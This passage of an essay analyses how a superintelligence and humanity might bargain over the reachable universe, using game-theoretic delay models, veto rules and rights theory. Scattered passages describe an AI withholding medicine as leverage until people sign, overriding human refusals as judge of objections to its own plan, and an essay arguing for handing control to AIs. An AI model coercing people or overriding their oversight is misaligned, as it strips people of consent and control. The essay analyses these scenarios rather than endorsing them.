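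Some failures to agree are closer to misunderstandings. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) describes bargaining games between AI language models. In 24 cases where the players' interests conflicted, majority rule changed the status quo 15 times, while unanimity did so only twice, both times to everyone's benefit. A further 60 games, all played under unanimity, tested the effect of showing the players counts as well as a reminder of the votes needed. In 26 games, a change that would benefit everyone passed only when the players could see the counts, and in one game it passed only when they couldn't. The clearer display prevented many of these models' failures to agree on deals that were good for all of them.

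### When a veto leads to better decisions

All the models of delay so far assume that an early agreement is best. But a plan for the reachable universe may improve with more thought, and in that case majority rule can lead to a worse plan. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* describes research by Eraslan and Merlo in which majorities tend to settle too early when the thing they are dividing is expected to grow. The members of a majority can share a smaller amount among themselves now, but if they wait, they risk being left out when the larger amount is divided. If everyone has a veto, nobody runs that risk, so they can all wait. A bare majority might therefore approve the superintelligence's half-good plan on the first day, even if another thousand years would have made it much better.

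A veto can also lead to better offers. Bond and Eraslan (2010), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, consider a proposer who adapts the offer to the voting rule. Under unanimity, the proposer offers more, and the voters are better off on average. Sometimes even the proposer prefers unanimity, because a moderate offer is then very likely to pass. But these benefits arise only if the voters largely agree on what makes an offer good. If their values are mostly private, and the most reluctant voter would reject even the most generous offer, the chance of acceptance again falls to zero as the group grows.

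Deals are easier when there is more than one decision to make, since people can give way on what matters less to them. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, simulated committees that trade votes across several proposals, and found cases in which unanimity did better than majority rule. A superintelligence could offer people choices about many things, such as the Milky Way, the Earth and the treatment of digital minds, rather than a yes-or-no vote on the whole plan, which would leave them nothing to trade. It could then look for a package that everybody liked.

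### What a superintelligence could change

Lehrer and Neeman say that if everyone's preferences were known, it would not be hard to design payments that left everybody better off, whenever such payments exist. A superintelligence might know people well enough to do this without relying on what they claimed. Exaggerating a loss would then achieve nothing, which would remove the reason for Mailath and Postlewaite's result. But the superintelligence's estimates would have to be extremely good. If it underestimated the loss of one person in a million, it would still offer 8,000 people too little.

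The superintelligence could allow for such mistakes by being generous. Mailath and Postlewaite's result requires compensation to come from the group, and here it would come from the reachable universe. Giving every person a million stars would use about eight millionths of the reachable universe, on Ord's lowest count of stars, which is as much as would be lost by waiting 46,000 years. If a million stars were enough for the most reluctant person whom compensation could persuade, the superintelligence could make everyone the same offer, and it wouldn't matter who was exaggerating.

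A superintelligence could also do without anonymity. Other economists have shown that if people's values are even slightly correlated, a planner can get them to report those values truthfully by offering each person carefully chosen bets on what the others will report. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this could work in large groups, partly because the planner would have to track how each person's views relate to everyone else's. For eight billion people, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would be less of an obstacle for a superintelligence able to plan the settlement of 20 billion galaxies. But the scheme also requires a known link between what people want and what they believe about others, and more computing power would not create one.

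In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, delays occur even though the players have no secrets, so a superintelligence could not prevent them by knowing everything about everyone. It could help by publicly proposing equal shares, so that people who would be content with an equal share all expect the others to ask for the same. It could also announce that its first offer was final, which would make holding out pointless, but only if people believed it. They would have reason to doubt it, because the superintelligence would lose less by giving one stubborn person a galaxy than by waiting another year. The superintelligence would therefore need to bind itself in a way it could not later undo.

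None of this would win over people who object on principle. Nothing would compensate them, so the reply to Guttman fails in their case, and even a superintelligence that knew their wishes perfectly could not find an offer they would accept. It could still try to persuade them, or people could decide that some refusals are not morally binding. Otherwise, the launch never happens as long as at least one such person is always alive.

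## Do patient negotiators take longer to agree?

Suppose nobody objects on principle and all eight billion people have let a single delegate negotiate for them. The delegate and the superintelligence both want the launch and disagree only about shares. Each wants 60% of the reachable galaxies, with 40% for the other. A year of stalemate loses about one part in five billion of those galaxies, so they could apparently argue for a thousand years and lose very little.

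If a year's delay does almost no harm, each side can see that it would lose almost nothing by holding out for another year, and that the other side might give in. In the simplest model of a standoff, the parties wait so much longer that they lose as much in total as they would if each year's delay did great harm.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Economists call this model a war of attrition, a term biologists also use for two animals fighting over a prize until one gives up. Let a be the larger share and b the smaller, with a + b = 1. Either side can end the standoff at any time by accepting b. Both discount at a yearly rate r, and neither knows when the other will give in.

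A side that concedes now gets b. If it waits a little longer, it loses value at the rate rb, but its rival may concede first, and then it gains a − b. Suppose the rival concedes at a rate of λ per year. If λ is high, waiting is clearly better, and if λ is low, conceding at once is better. For both sides to remain unsure when the other will stop, the gain and the loss have to balance:

λ(a − b) = rb, so λ = rb / (a − b)

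Since either side may concede, agreement arrives at twice this rate, and the mean delay is

1 / (2λ) = (a − b) / (2br)

At this balance, conceding immediately is as good as any other plan, so each side can expect a value of b and no more. Together they expect 2b out of a + b. The fraction of the value they lose is therefore

(a − b) / (a + b)

The discount rate doesn't affect the total loss from delay, because halving the rate halves the loss from each year of delay but doubles how long the delay lasts.

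With a 60/40 split, the two sides lose one fifth of the value to delay on average, however patient they are. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the mean delay is 12.5 years. If both sides care only about cosmic resources, delay matters to them only because galaxies move out of reach, so their discount rate r is the rate of that loss, 1.8 in ten billion a year. The mean delay is then about 1.4 billion years, and the chance of a deal in the first thousand years is less than one in a million.

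| Split | Value lost | Mean delay at 2% a year | Mean delay at the loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 2% | 1 year | 110 million years |
| 60/40 | 20% | 12.5 years | 1.4 billion years |
| 75/25 | 50% | 50 years | 5.6 billion years |
| 90/10 | 80% | 200 years | 22 billion years |

The impatient pair's lost fifth comes mostly from their own impatience, since their 12.5 years of negotiation put only about two parts in a billion of the reachable universe out of reach. The patient pair care more about the distant future but do far more damage to it, because they lose a fifth of the reachable galaxies, or four billion.

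This applies a standard model to an extreme case and is not a forecast. The constant loss rate is a close approximation. A bigger reservation is that the game has other equilibria. In some, one side gives in at the start with some probability, which reduces the average loss. If everyone expects one side never to give in, the other accepts the smaller share at once and nothing is lost.

Something else would probably interrupt a standoff of a billion years. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance of catastrophe each year, which works just like a discount rate. The standoff then lasts about 2,000 years on average, but it has a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe, so the expected loss is still a fifth.

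### Inflation, trade and the arms race

Governments have had standoffs of this kind over who should pay to end an inflation. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1989) ask why countries keep running deficits that everyone knows have to end. After the First World War, the parties in France, Germany and Italy agreed that the deficits had to end. The right wanted to close them with indirect taxes and proportional income taxes, while the left wanted levies on capital and more progressive income taxes.

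In their model, the group that gives in pays more than half of the new taxes. Neither group knows how badly the other is suffering from the inflation. Each holds out until the harm from waiting another moment equals the expected gain from the chance that the other gives in. Agreement comes later when the tax burden is more unequal, just as a wider gap between a and b lengthens the delay above. The side that finally concedes often accepts terms much like those it had refused. Raymond Poincaré's 1926 programme, which stabilised the French currency, closely resembled his programme of 1924.

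The evidence on what ends these standoffs is less encouraging. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) studied a large sample of countries and found that stabilisations are more likely in a crisis, at the start of a new government's term and under governments with few constraints. A superintelligence and a delegate for humanity might have no elections or changes of government to break the deadlock, and losing three galaxies a year at a distance of 16.5 billion light years would not feel like a crisis to anyone.

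*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) examines how patience affects delay. Political scientists had generally thought that a long future helps states to cooperate, because a state that expects to deal with another for decades has more to lose by cheating. Fearon accepts this but points out that the states must first choose which agreement to keep. If it will bind them for decades, better terms are worth more, so each state has more reason to hold out for them. In his model, two states each hold out for a different treaty until one gives in, and the mean delay grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero. If going without a treaty does no harm beyond the missed benefits, his formula is the same as the one above.

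Losses from going without a treaty can greatly shorten the wait. In one of his examples, each state loses five times the yearly difference between the two treaties for every year without one, and both discount at 10%. They settle within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium. In another version, each state knows only its own loss from going without a treaty. The delay still averages about 1/r, where r is the discount rate, so a lower rate means a longer wait.

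Fearon's historical evidence fits the idea but tests it only weakly. States often agree quickly on short-lived matters, such as a joint intervention to steady a currency, while disputes over borders can last for generations. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued against giving up the United States' advantage in the arms race for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely. Fearon grants that a government's discount rate is hard to measure and that many other things delay treaties. Borders may also be harder to settle simply because people care more about them.

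### Why not split the difference?

In the war of attrition model, the two sides can choose only between a 60/40 and a 40/60 split. Two sides dividing 20 billion galaxies could also agree on 50/50 or almost any other split. Allowing these other splits can remove the delay entirely.

In the model of Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two sides take turns to propose any division they like, and the other accepts or refuses. Each knows everything about the other. Let d₁ and d₂ be the value that each side places today on one unit received a round later. Side 1 keeps x when it proposes, and side 2 keeps y when it proposes. Side 2 will accept an offer that is as good as waiting a round to make its own proposal, and so will side 1:

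1 − x = d₂y

1 − y = d₁x

Solving these gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

Side 1 offers this division in the first round and side 2 accepts it, because both can work out that side 2 would gain nothing by refusing. If each round of delay reduces the value to both sides by 10%, side 1 gets about 53%. As both sides become more patient, their shares approach half each, but they still agree in the first round, so in this model patient negotiators take no longer than impatient ones.

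Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, show that the delay returns with the mere possibility that each side is obstinate, meaning that it always demands a certain share and never accepts less. A flexible side then has reason to imitate an obstinate one. Proposing a compromise would reveal that it is flexible, and the other side could then keep up its own demand and expect to get it. When the two can make offers often enough, suggesting a compromise amounts to accepting the other side's demand, so they are back in a war of attrition even though they can propose any division.

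If both sides are equally patient and each might be obstinate, insisting on 60%, each flexible side concedes at the same rate as before, 2r. The expected loss is a little over a fifth, whatever r is. The main difference is that concessions eventually stop, because only obstinate bargainers are left. If each side had a 1% chance of being obstinate, concessions would stop after 115 years at a 2% discount rate and after nearly 13 billion years at the loss rate. There would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that both sides were obstinate and never agreed.

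Abreu and Gul also find that the delay disappears if there are many demands about which a bargainer might be obstinate, and obstinacy of every kind is very rare. Flexible bargainers then choose demands that are nearly compatible. So the danger depends on whether each side can plausibly claim that it will never accept less than some large share. A delegate who answers to eight billion people could make that claim quite convincingly. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) report that people in laboratory games based on this theory did imitate the obstinate players whom the experimenters had introduced.

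However, more patient negotiators don't necessarily take longer to agree. *Perfect Equilibria in Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) covers negotiations in which the parties' earnings while they disagree depend on how they treat each other. Patient parties who know everything about each other may then delay, but the length of the delay depends on those earnings and not on the discount rate. This model might fit better if a superintelligence was supplying medicine during the talks and could threaten to stop.

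Yao (2024), in *Brook no compromise*, leaves out discounting altogether. Two factions want different reforms, and neither knows whether the other would rather keep the status quo than accept its second choice. From time to time, each gets a chance to rule out the other's reform for good. Factions that are willing to compromise wait to learn more about their opponent, but not forever, because the opponent might act first. Delay is useful here because a faction that rules out the other's reform too early may leave an uncompromising opponent with no reform it will accept. In 2017, Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives proposed a partial repeal of Barack Obama's health law, expecting their most conservative members to support it. Those members wanted a fuller repeal and withheld their votes, and the law stayed in place.

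A standoff can therefore last very long only if both sides hold fixed positions and nothing forces either to move. Two equally patient parties with a lot at stake could easily end up in this situation.

### A patient AI and mortal humans

A superintelligence and humanity would probably not be equally patient. If a machine expected to last for billions of years, its only loss from waiting might be the galaxies that went out of reach. Most people now alive will be dead within a century. They may care about what happens after that, but few would value a benefit in a thousand years as much as one today.

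The basic war of attrition model handles this case badly because it favors the less patient side. In its equilibrium, each side concedes at a rate that keeps the other undecided about whether to give in. That takes frequent concessions from the AI, because the humans are impatient, and hardly any from the humans, because the AI is patient. If people discount at 3% a year, the AI concedes at 6% a year and the humans almost never do. Abreu and Gul rule out this equilibrium by adding a small chance that a negotiator is obstinate. In their model, flexible humans facing a far more patient AI give in almost immediately.

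Rubinstein's formula also gives a quick agreement, on very unequal terms. When offers follow each other rapidly, humanity's share approaches

AI's discount rate / (AI's discount rate + humans' discount rate)

With discount rates of 1.8 in ten billion for the AI and 3% for humans, humanity gets about six parts in a billion and the AI gets the rest. In a variant where each side loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage, the side that loses less gets everything if it makes the first offer, however small the difference.

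Six parts in a billion is about 120 galaxies, compared with the single galaxy in Bostrom's preserve. On Ord's lowest count of stars, that is more than 700 stars for each person alive. The expansion of space would put about as much out of reach in 33 years, so the AI would give up roughly what it would lose by waiting that long. If it used the rest as well as possible, almost no cosmic value would be lost. But the talks might also cover who governs the Earth and what people may do there, and the more patient side could get its way on those questions too.

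Real people might refuse such an offer. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave the players unequal discount rates and found that the results depended on fairness and learning as well as rational calculation. The model that best fitted the results included a tendency to reject unfair offers. If the AI expected people to refuse, it would have to offer more.

Holding out works best for people who will never give in. Suppose both sides demand 60%, humans discount at 3% a year, and there is a 1% chance that the AI will never give in either. In Abreu and Gul's model, a flexible AI gives in to such people within 77 years, and the delay loses about one part in 70 million of the reachable universe. People who were only pretending that they would never give in would mostly have done so on the first day.

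### Evening up the terms

A danger that threatens both sides makes the AI less patient. With the same 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe, humanity's share in Rubinstein's formula rises from six parts in a billion to about a third of 1%, or 66 million galaxies. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses bargaining in which the only reason to settle is the risk that talks break down. In such bargaining, if both sides face the same risk and value each galaxy equally, they split the galaxies about evenly. An AI that cared about the people dying during the talks would also be in a hurry, and would have to accept a smaller share.

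Longer lives would directly increase the number of galaxies humanity gets. If the risk of dying were people's only reason for impatience, they would get about 470 galaxies at the 2025 death rate of 0.77% a year, and about 5,100 at the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes for a world with a superintelligence's medicine. An AI that wanted to keep as many galaxies as possible would therefore have reason to withhold the medicine until people had signed the agreement.

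People with no natural limit to their lives, and no other reason to prefer earlier benefits, would be as patient as the AI, so Rubinstein's formula would give them half. But wars of attrition last longest when both sides are this patient. If both sides took up fixed positions, the same patience that gave people fair terms could delay agreement by a billion years.

Piazolo and Vanberg note that majority rule can penalise a patient party because the others may leave it out of the agreement. But the other parties can't leave out a superintelligence if only it can carry out the launch.

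The AI's makers could instead bind it to fair terms before the talks began. Suppose everyone knew that it could neither demand more than half the galaxies nor accept less. It would then be an obstinate bargainer with a moderate demand. Flexible humans would gain nothing by waiting, so they would agree on the first day, however impatient they were. Someone would still have to decide beforehand what counts as fair, and people who thought half was too little might be obstinate too. If they would never accept less than 60%, and the AI could never give more than 50%, the talks would never end.

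## Whose refusal counts, and can it be overridden?

If one person never agrees, a superintelligence that needs everyone's consent will still be waiting when nearly all the galaxies are out of reach. Whether it may go ahead over that person's objection depends on what right they have to stop it. On some moral views, the size of the loss hardly affects the answer.

Suppose Ada objects to settling a galaxy 16 billion light years away because she thinks people have no business there. She will never see it, and no signal from its settlers could ever reach Earth. Bram, another holdout, lives on a farm that the superintelligence wants to take apart to build its first probes.

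### Rights as side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished goals, which are to be achieved as fully as possible, from side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuing any goal. Suppose a mob will riot and violate many people's rights unless the authorities punish an innocent man. They should punish him if the goal is to minimize violations, but if his right is a side constraint, they may not, however many violations the punishment would prevent. Nozick thought the right was a side constraint because the man has only one life, and other people's gains don't make up for what he loses.

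On this view, the galaxies that drift out of reach while Bram refuses are no reason to take his farm, however many there are.

But even Nozick's very strict rights would give Ada no veto over the galaxy, because side constraints protect only what people have rights over, and she doesn't own the galaxy. Nozick thought, roughly, that people may take unowned things as long as this leaves nobody worse off than before. Settling a place that Ada could never visit or hear from seems to pass this test. He also denied that people have a right to a say in whatever affects them. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will greatly affect all four, but that doesn't give them a right to vote on it.

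Bram's veto is easy to respect, since the superintelligence could build its probes from an asteroid. If it left the whole Solar System alone for ever, it would give up one star out of at least 10²¹, which is less than it would lose by waiting a fifth of a millisecond.

### When a constraint gives way

Suppose that only Bram's farm will do. Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether people may violate side constraints to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists think people may violate a constraint when keeping it would have sufficiently terrible results, but not for ordinary gains.

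Taking the farm cannot bring back galaxies that are already out of reach, so only preventing future losses can justify it. If Bram would change his mind within a year, taking the farm today saves about three galaxies. If he and his heirs will never give it up, taking it saves almost all 20 billion.

It is less clear that leaving galaxies empty is a catastrophe. In the usual examples, something terrible happens to people, such as a bomb destroying a city, but nobody suffers in an empty galaxy, and people on Earth could go on living well. Anyone who holds a person-affecting view would see no horror here. But many people think human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent an enormous future. Most of that future would also be lost if humanity stayed on one planet forever. It is hard to count this loss as a large part of what makes extinction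 catastrophic and then ignore it when galaxies are left empty.

But counting unlived lives in full would leave almost nothing of the constraint. By the lower of Bostrom's two estimates, each second of delay loses more than a thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth. A threshold low enough to permit killing Bram to save a city would also permit killing him to launch one second sooner.

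Threshold deontologists could avoid this by giving unlived lives much less weight than lives in danger, or by defining the threshold as a share of everything at stake. At a loss rate of 1.8 parts in ten billion a year, the reachable universe takes about 55 million years to shrink by 1%. If the threshold were 1%, the superintelligence could override only a refusal that would otherwise last at least that long. Bram could then hold out for longer than any human institution has existed, but he couldn't block the launch for ever. But any such figure is somewhat arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it.

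### A veto for everyone at risk

Even if the superintelligence leaves everyone's home alone, launching might expose people to some small danger. Nozick asked how slight a chance of harm it takes to violate somebody's rights. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that rights theories have no good answer. If a right not to be killed included a right against every risk of being killed, nobody could drive through a town where one resident objected. Nozick noted that ignoring risks below some probability would be out of place in a tradition that sets no minimum for harms, where even stealing a pin violates someone's rights.

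Hansson then considers requiring everyone's actual consent, which would result in "a society of stalemates". For example, you could veto my driving, and I could veto your coal fire because its smoke endangers my health.

Vetoes work better in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that patients have a veto despite not being experts. But a patient who refuses an operation stops only their own, while Ada's refusal would stop the launch for everybody.

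Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses a dilemma from Hansson's later work. Giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. But without a veto for everyone, some people could not opt out, so Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent. Häggström agrees that the medical model of consent doesn't fit. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it.

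Hansson has also argued that asking for consent gives people too small a role, because they can accept or reject a finished plan but don't help work out the alternatives. This is a good objection to holding a single yes-or-no vote on the reachable universe, and a reason to start the discussion before the plan is complete.

Even so, Hansson thinks more than the total harm matters. He imagines a gas leak in a factory that only one repairman can fix, with a 90% chance that he will die in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Ten of them would die on average, so counting expected deaths favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because that would be unfair to him.

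His own proposal, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override it only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this test because each driver endangers the others and all of them get to travel.

A launch could meet this condition for Ada. She would bear the same small risk as everyone else, and she would gain if the plan gave her a fair share of the benefits. But she might say she wants none of them. Whether the launch is to her advantage then depends on whether her own wishes determine what is good for her or someone else may judge that.

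It is much harder to justify taking Bram's farm in this way. He would certainly lose his home, while almost nobody else would lose anything. Governments that take land for a railway try to make this fair by paying the owner, and the superintelligence could offer Bram a much larger farm. If this is the only farm he wants, the exchange would still leave him worse off.

### What people would have agreed to

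When a patient is unconscious, a surgeon may operate if the patient would have agreed. This is called hypothetical consent, and in medicine it depends on what that particular patient believes and wants. Most people would accept a blood transfusion in an emergency, but a Jehovah's Witness might refuse one even if they would die without it.

Some political philosophers ask instead what any reasonable person would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls, for example, imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Yudkowsky's scheme falls somewhere between actual consent and this hypothetical agreement, since it starts from what real people want and then idealises those wishes.

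Guessing what an unconscious patient would want shows respect for the patient, but Ada and Bram are awake and have said no. If Bram refuses only because he mistakenly thinks he will be homeless, the superintelligence can correct him and ask again.

Rawls's approach would let the superintelligence override more refusals. People who didn't know who they would turn out to be might well agree that one person should not be able to block the launch for ever, since each would have only a tiny chance of being Ada. They might even agree to let the superintelligence take Bram's farm if it paid him generously.

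Bram could answer with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls that a hypothetical contract binds nobody because it is not a contract. The imaginary people may have good reasons to let the superintelligence take the farm. But then the reasons themselves have to justify taking it, and the imaginary people's agreement seems to add nothing.

### Refusals that it is wrong to give

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, David Estlund (2005) notes that people usually think a yes counts only if it meets certain standards, such as not being forced or obtained by deception, while a no counts automatically. He argues that a no can also be void, if refusing was wrong. The person is then bound as if they had agreed, because they ought to have agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

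In Estlund's main example, a flight attendant is trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says, and he refuses. On the usual theory, Joe may have a duty to help people, but the attendant has no authority over him because he didn't accept it. He would escape her authority by behaving badly. Estlund finds this implausible and concludes that Joe has to obey, even if the attendant makes a small mistake, such as sending him for bandages when it would be wiser to find water first.

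Estlund doesn't think that every wrongful refusal is void. He compares three more:

- Someone who refuses to lend an idle car to a friend who has often lent them one is behaving badly, but the friend still may not take it.
- A person who wrongly refuses to let someone touch them has still refused, and the touching remains forbidden.
- A person who never lets their flatmate play music eventually loses the right to object.

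Estlund says he doesn't know exactly what separates these cases. He suggests that it may matter whether overriding the refusal would interfere with someone's body or property. Authority by itself interferes with neither, since it only gives a person a duty to obey. Ben Saunders takes the idea further. He argues that if it is wrong to withhold consent, the lack of consent may have no force, and that this could justify using the organs of dead people who never agreed to donate them.

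Bram's farm is like the car in that it remains his even if he is selfish to refuse. Saunders's argument has limited force against him, because Bram still needs his home, while the dead no longer need their organs.

Ada's case is closer to the music example, because nobody owns the galaxies and many people have an interest in what happens to them. Her objection to settling one galaxy is like a request for a quiet evening, and the superintelligence could leave that galaxy alone. If 8,000 people each ruled out a different galaxy, the total loss would be less than the loss from waiting 3,000 years. But if Ada objected to ever settling any galaxy, she would be more like the flatmate who never allows music.

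Estlund's argument would void Ada's refusal only if it was wrong of her to refuse, and the project's great value isn't enough to make it wrong. He imagines that one religion is true and a temple to its god would be immensely valuable. Even then, everyone else wouldn't be obliged to help build it. People do have to help save someone who is drowning, but filling empty galaxies with happy people seems more like building the temple, since nobody is in trouble while the galaxies stay empty. And if Ada refuses because she fears the settlers will create minds that suffer, she may not be doing anything wrong.

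Normative consent can also make asking unnecessary. Estlund argues that if Joe would be under the attendant's authority whether he said yes or no, it makes no difference whether she asked him. A superintelligence that was certain anyone would be wrong to refuse could therefore launch without asking.

This would make the superintelligence the judge of objections to its own plan. It might be an excellent judge, but Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Estlund has elsewhere warned against the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better than other people gives someone the right to rule them. The attendant's position and the emergency both matter in Estlund's example, and a superintelligence with billions of years to spare can hardly claim an emergency.

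### Who should be asked?

Unlike Ada and Bram, animals, future people and digital minds that nobody has created yet cannot speak for themselves. Waiting for living humans to decide is also a choice made on behalf of these groups. Animals would go on living and dying as they do now, unless the superintelligence could help them in the meantime. The people who might have lived in the lost galaxies would never exist.

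According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), points out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. He proposes including everyone whom any possible decision could affect, and accepts that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

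A vote on the launch might also include people who will exist only if it goes ahead. With ten billion people around each of 10²¹ stars, there would be 10³¹ people at any one time, or more than 10²¹ for each person now alive. If their lives would be good, they would presumably all vote yes. Asking living people would then be pointless, because their votes would make no difference.

Different plans would also create different people, and each group would probably support the plan that created it. Filling the galaxies with biological humans would create one group, and filling them with hedonium would create another. Someone would have to choose a plan before knowing which group's votes to count, but the vote was supposed to choose the plan.

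One solution is to count only those who exist now or will exist whatever people decide. Animals and children would then need representatives, as would the people born during the wait. This rule is reasonable on a person-affecting view, but someone who thinks possible lives matter just as much will think it excludes nearly everyone with a stake in the decision.

Digital minds that already exist could vote, but somebody might be able to copy them. A company that copied one mind a billion times overnight would add a billion voters who agreed with one another. Voting rules that work well for people would then let the computers' owners choose the result.

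Some digital minds might also have stronger claims than any human. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) discusses the worry that beings with greater mental capacities might have a higher moral status, and with it a legitimate claim to most of the available resources, even at humanity's expense. Nozick had similarly asked whether beings from another galaxy could use us for the greater good if they stood to us as we are usually thought to stand to animals. If so, the superintelligence itself might have a stronger claim than Bram to the land under his house. But it would need to be conscious or have interests of some other kind, and its intelligence alone does not establish either.

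### Would human control shut more beings out?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that concern for those who have no say is a reason to give AI more power. He wants humanity to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments. He would first require strong evidence that the AIs were aligned, good at philosophy and reliable in lower-stakes work.

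The essay answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans. It argues that almost all future beings with feelings will probably be digital, and that people have a long record of ignoring the interests of those unlike themselves. If people stay in control, they might deny digital minds any rights, which is much worse than being outvoted. If digital minds had political rights, they would eventually make nearly every decision because there would be so many of them, so humans could stay in charge only by disenfranchising everyone else.

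The essay also questions whether having a say matters in itself. Children can't vote, and nobody thinks the public has to approve research into a new cancer drug. Perhaps democracy is valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions.

Finally, the essay draws on Bostrom's suggestion that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for each human. If handing over control raised the chance that people took those minds' interests seriously by just one in a million, it would help a billion of them on average for each human who lost their say. The essay argues that disenfranchising one person would be justified if it prevented a war that would wipe out a continent, and that the same reasoning applies to handing over control.

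The argument about numbers is powerful for anyone who adds up benefits across people. But a side constraint forbids adding them up, so the argument won't persuade someone who thinks the right to have a say is a side constraint. The war example might persuade a threshold deontologist, but a war kills people who already exist, while most of the digital minds in the calculation don't exist yet and may never exist.

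For the same reason, the argument is weaker against a delay than against permanent human control. If nobody creates digital minds while the superintelligence waits, none are denied a vote. Creating them in huge numbers and then ignoring them would be an injustice, but people could avoid it by settling digital minds' rights before creating them. The essay is mainly about whether to hand over control and covers the timing much less, although its author worries that short-term efforts to prevent a handover could make it less likely ever to happen.

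The cancer example also supports Bram's position. The public doesn't have to approve a new drug before researchers develop it, but each patient has to agree before a doctor gives it to them. People may have a right to refuse what someone wants to do to them or their homes, even if they have no right to vote on every important decision.

### Building it without asking

On the other side, Rost reports that prominent researchers regard developing superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity as "an impermissible imposition". He cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. None of the three is an academic philosopher. Aguirre argues that governments should block superintelligence for now and allow only AI tools that people can control.

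Much of this case depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Häggström compares the AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

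If a superintelligence is already known to be safe, this objection no longer applies. The remaining claim is that the future belongs to everyone, so a few people or machines may not decide it alone. Aguirre also makes this claim. He thinks people might eventually choose to let machines run the world, but that the choice should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a public statement from late 2025 whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Under these terms, proof of safety would not be enough to lift the ban without public support.

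But neither strong public support nor a decision by humanity as a whole has to be unanimous. Aguirre writes of "meaningful global inclusive discussion", which people could hold without giving Ada a veto. Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls it "a form of tyranny" for companies to build superintelligence without the public's permission. Estlund's title refers to the opposite danger, that one person's refusal could tyrannise everyone else.

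Aguirre also argues that waiting is the safer mistake, because almost everyone will still get the benefits if people wait until superintelligence is safe, whereas they could lose everything if they rush. The argument is strong while the danger lasts, although "almost everyone" is true only if the wait is short, since people die in the meantime. Once the danger has passed, the case for waiting has to depend instead on people's right to decide.

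Rost raises two problems with exercising that right. People may be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasons for its plan, however patiently it explains them. Bostrom's pictures and biographies could show them what the future would look like, but not why this plan was better than another. If consent has to be informed, their agreement might then be invalid, and people who refused wouldn't fully understand what they were refusing either.

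The other problem comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them as he pleases, even if he never uses it. By this standard, a kind superintelligence still dominates people if they have no effective way to challenge or control it. Asking for consent doesn't change this if the superintelligence can ignore the answer. Bram would keep his farm only as long as the superintelligence chose to respect his refusal, unless its makers had built it to be unable to override him.

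## How can consent be sought without losing most of the value?

Waiting for consent puts galaxies out of reach only because no probes are launched in the meantime. A superintelligence could launch them immediately, with instructions to hold whatever they reach and use none of it until they receive people's decision from Earth.

### Six hours of sunlight

Such a launch would take little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out the requirements while asking why we see no aliens. Their probe carries a small machine that lands on an asteroid, copies itself and then builds whatever else it needs. They think this machine could weigh 30 grams, since a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that produces more acorns. Most of the weight at launch is the rocket that slows the probe on arrival.

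The energy would come from a swarm of mirrors and collectors around the Sun. Machines would build these from the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the power from each batch to mine the next. This would use up Mercury in 31 years. The swarm could then launch probes toward every galaxy within range in hours.

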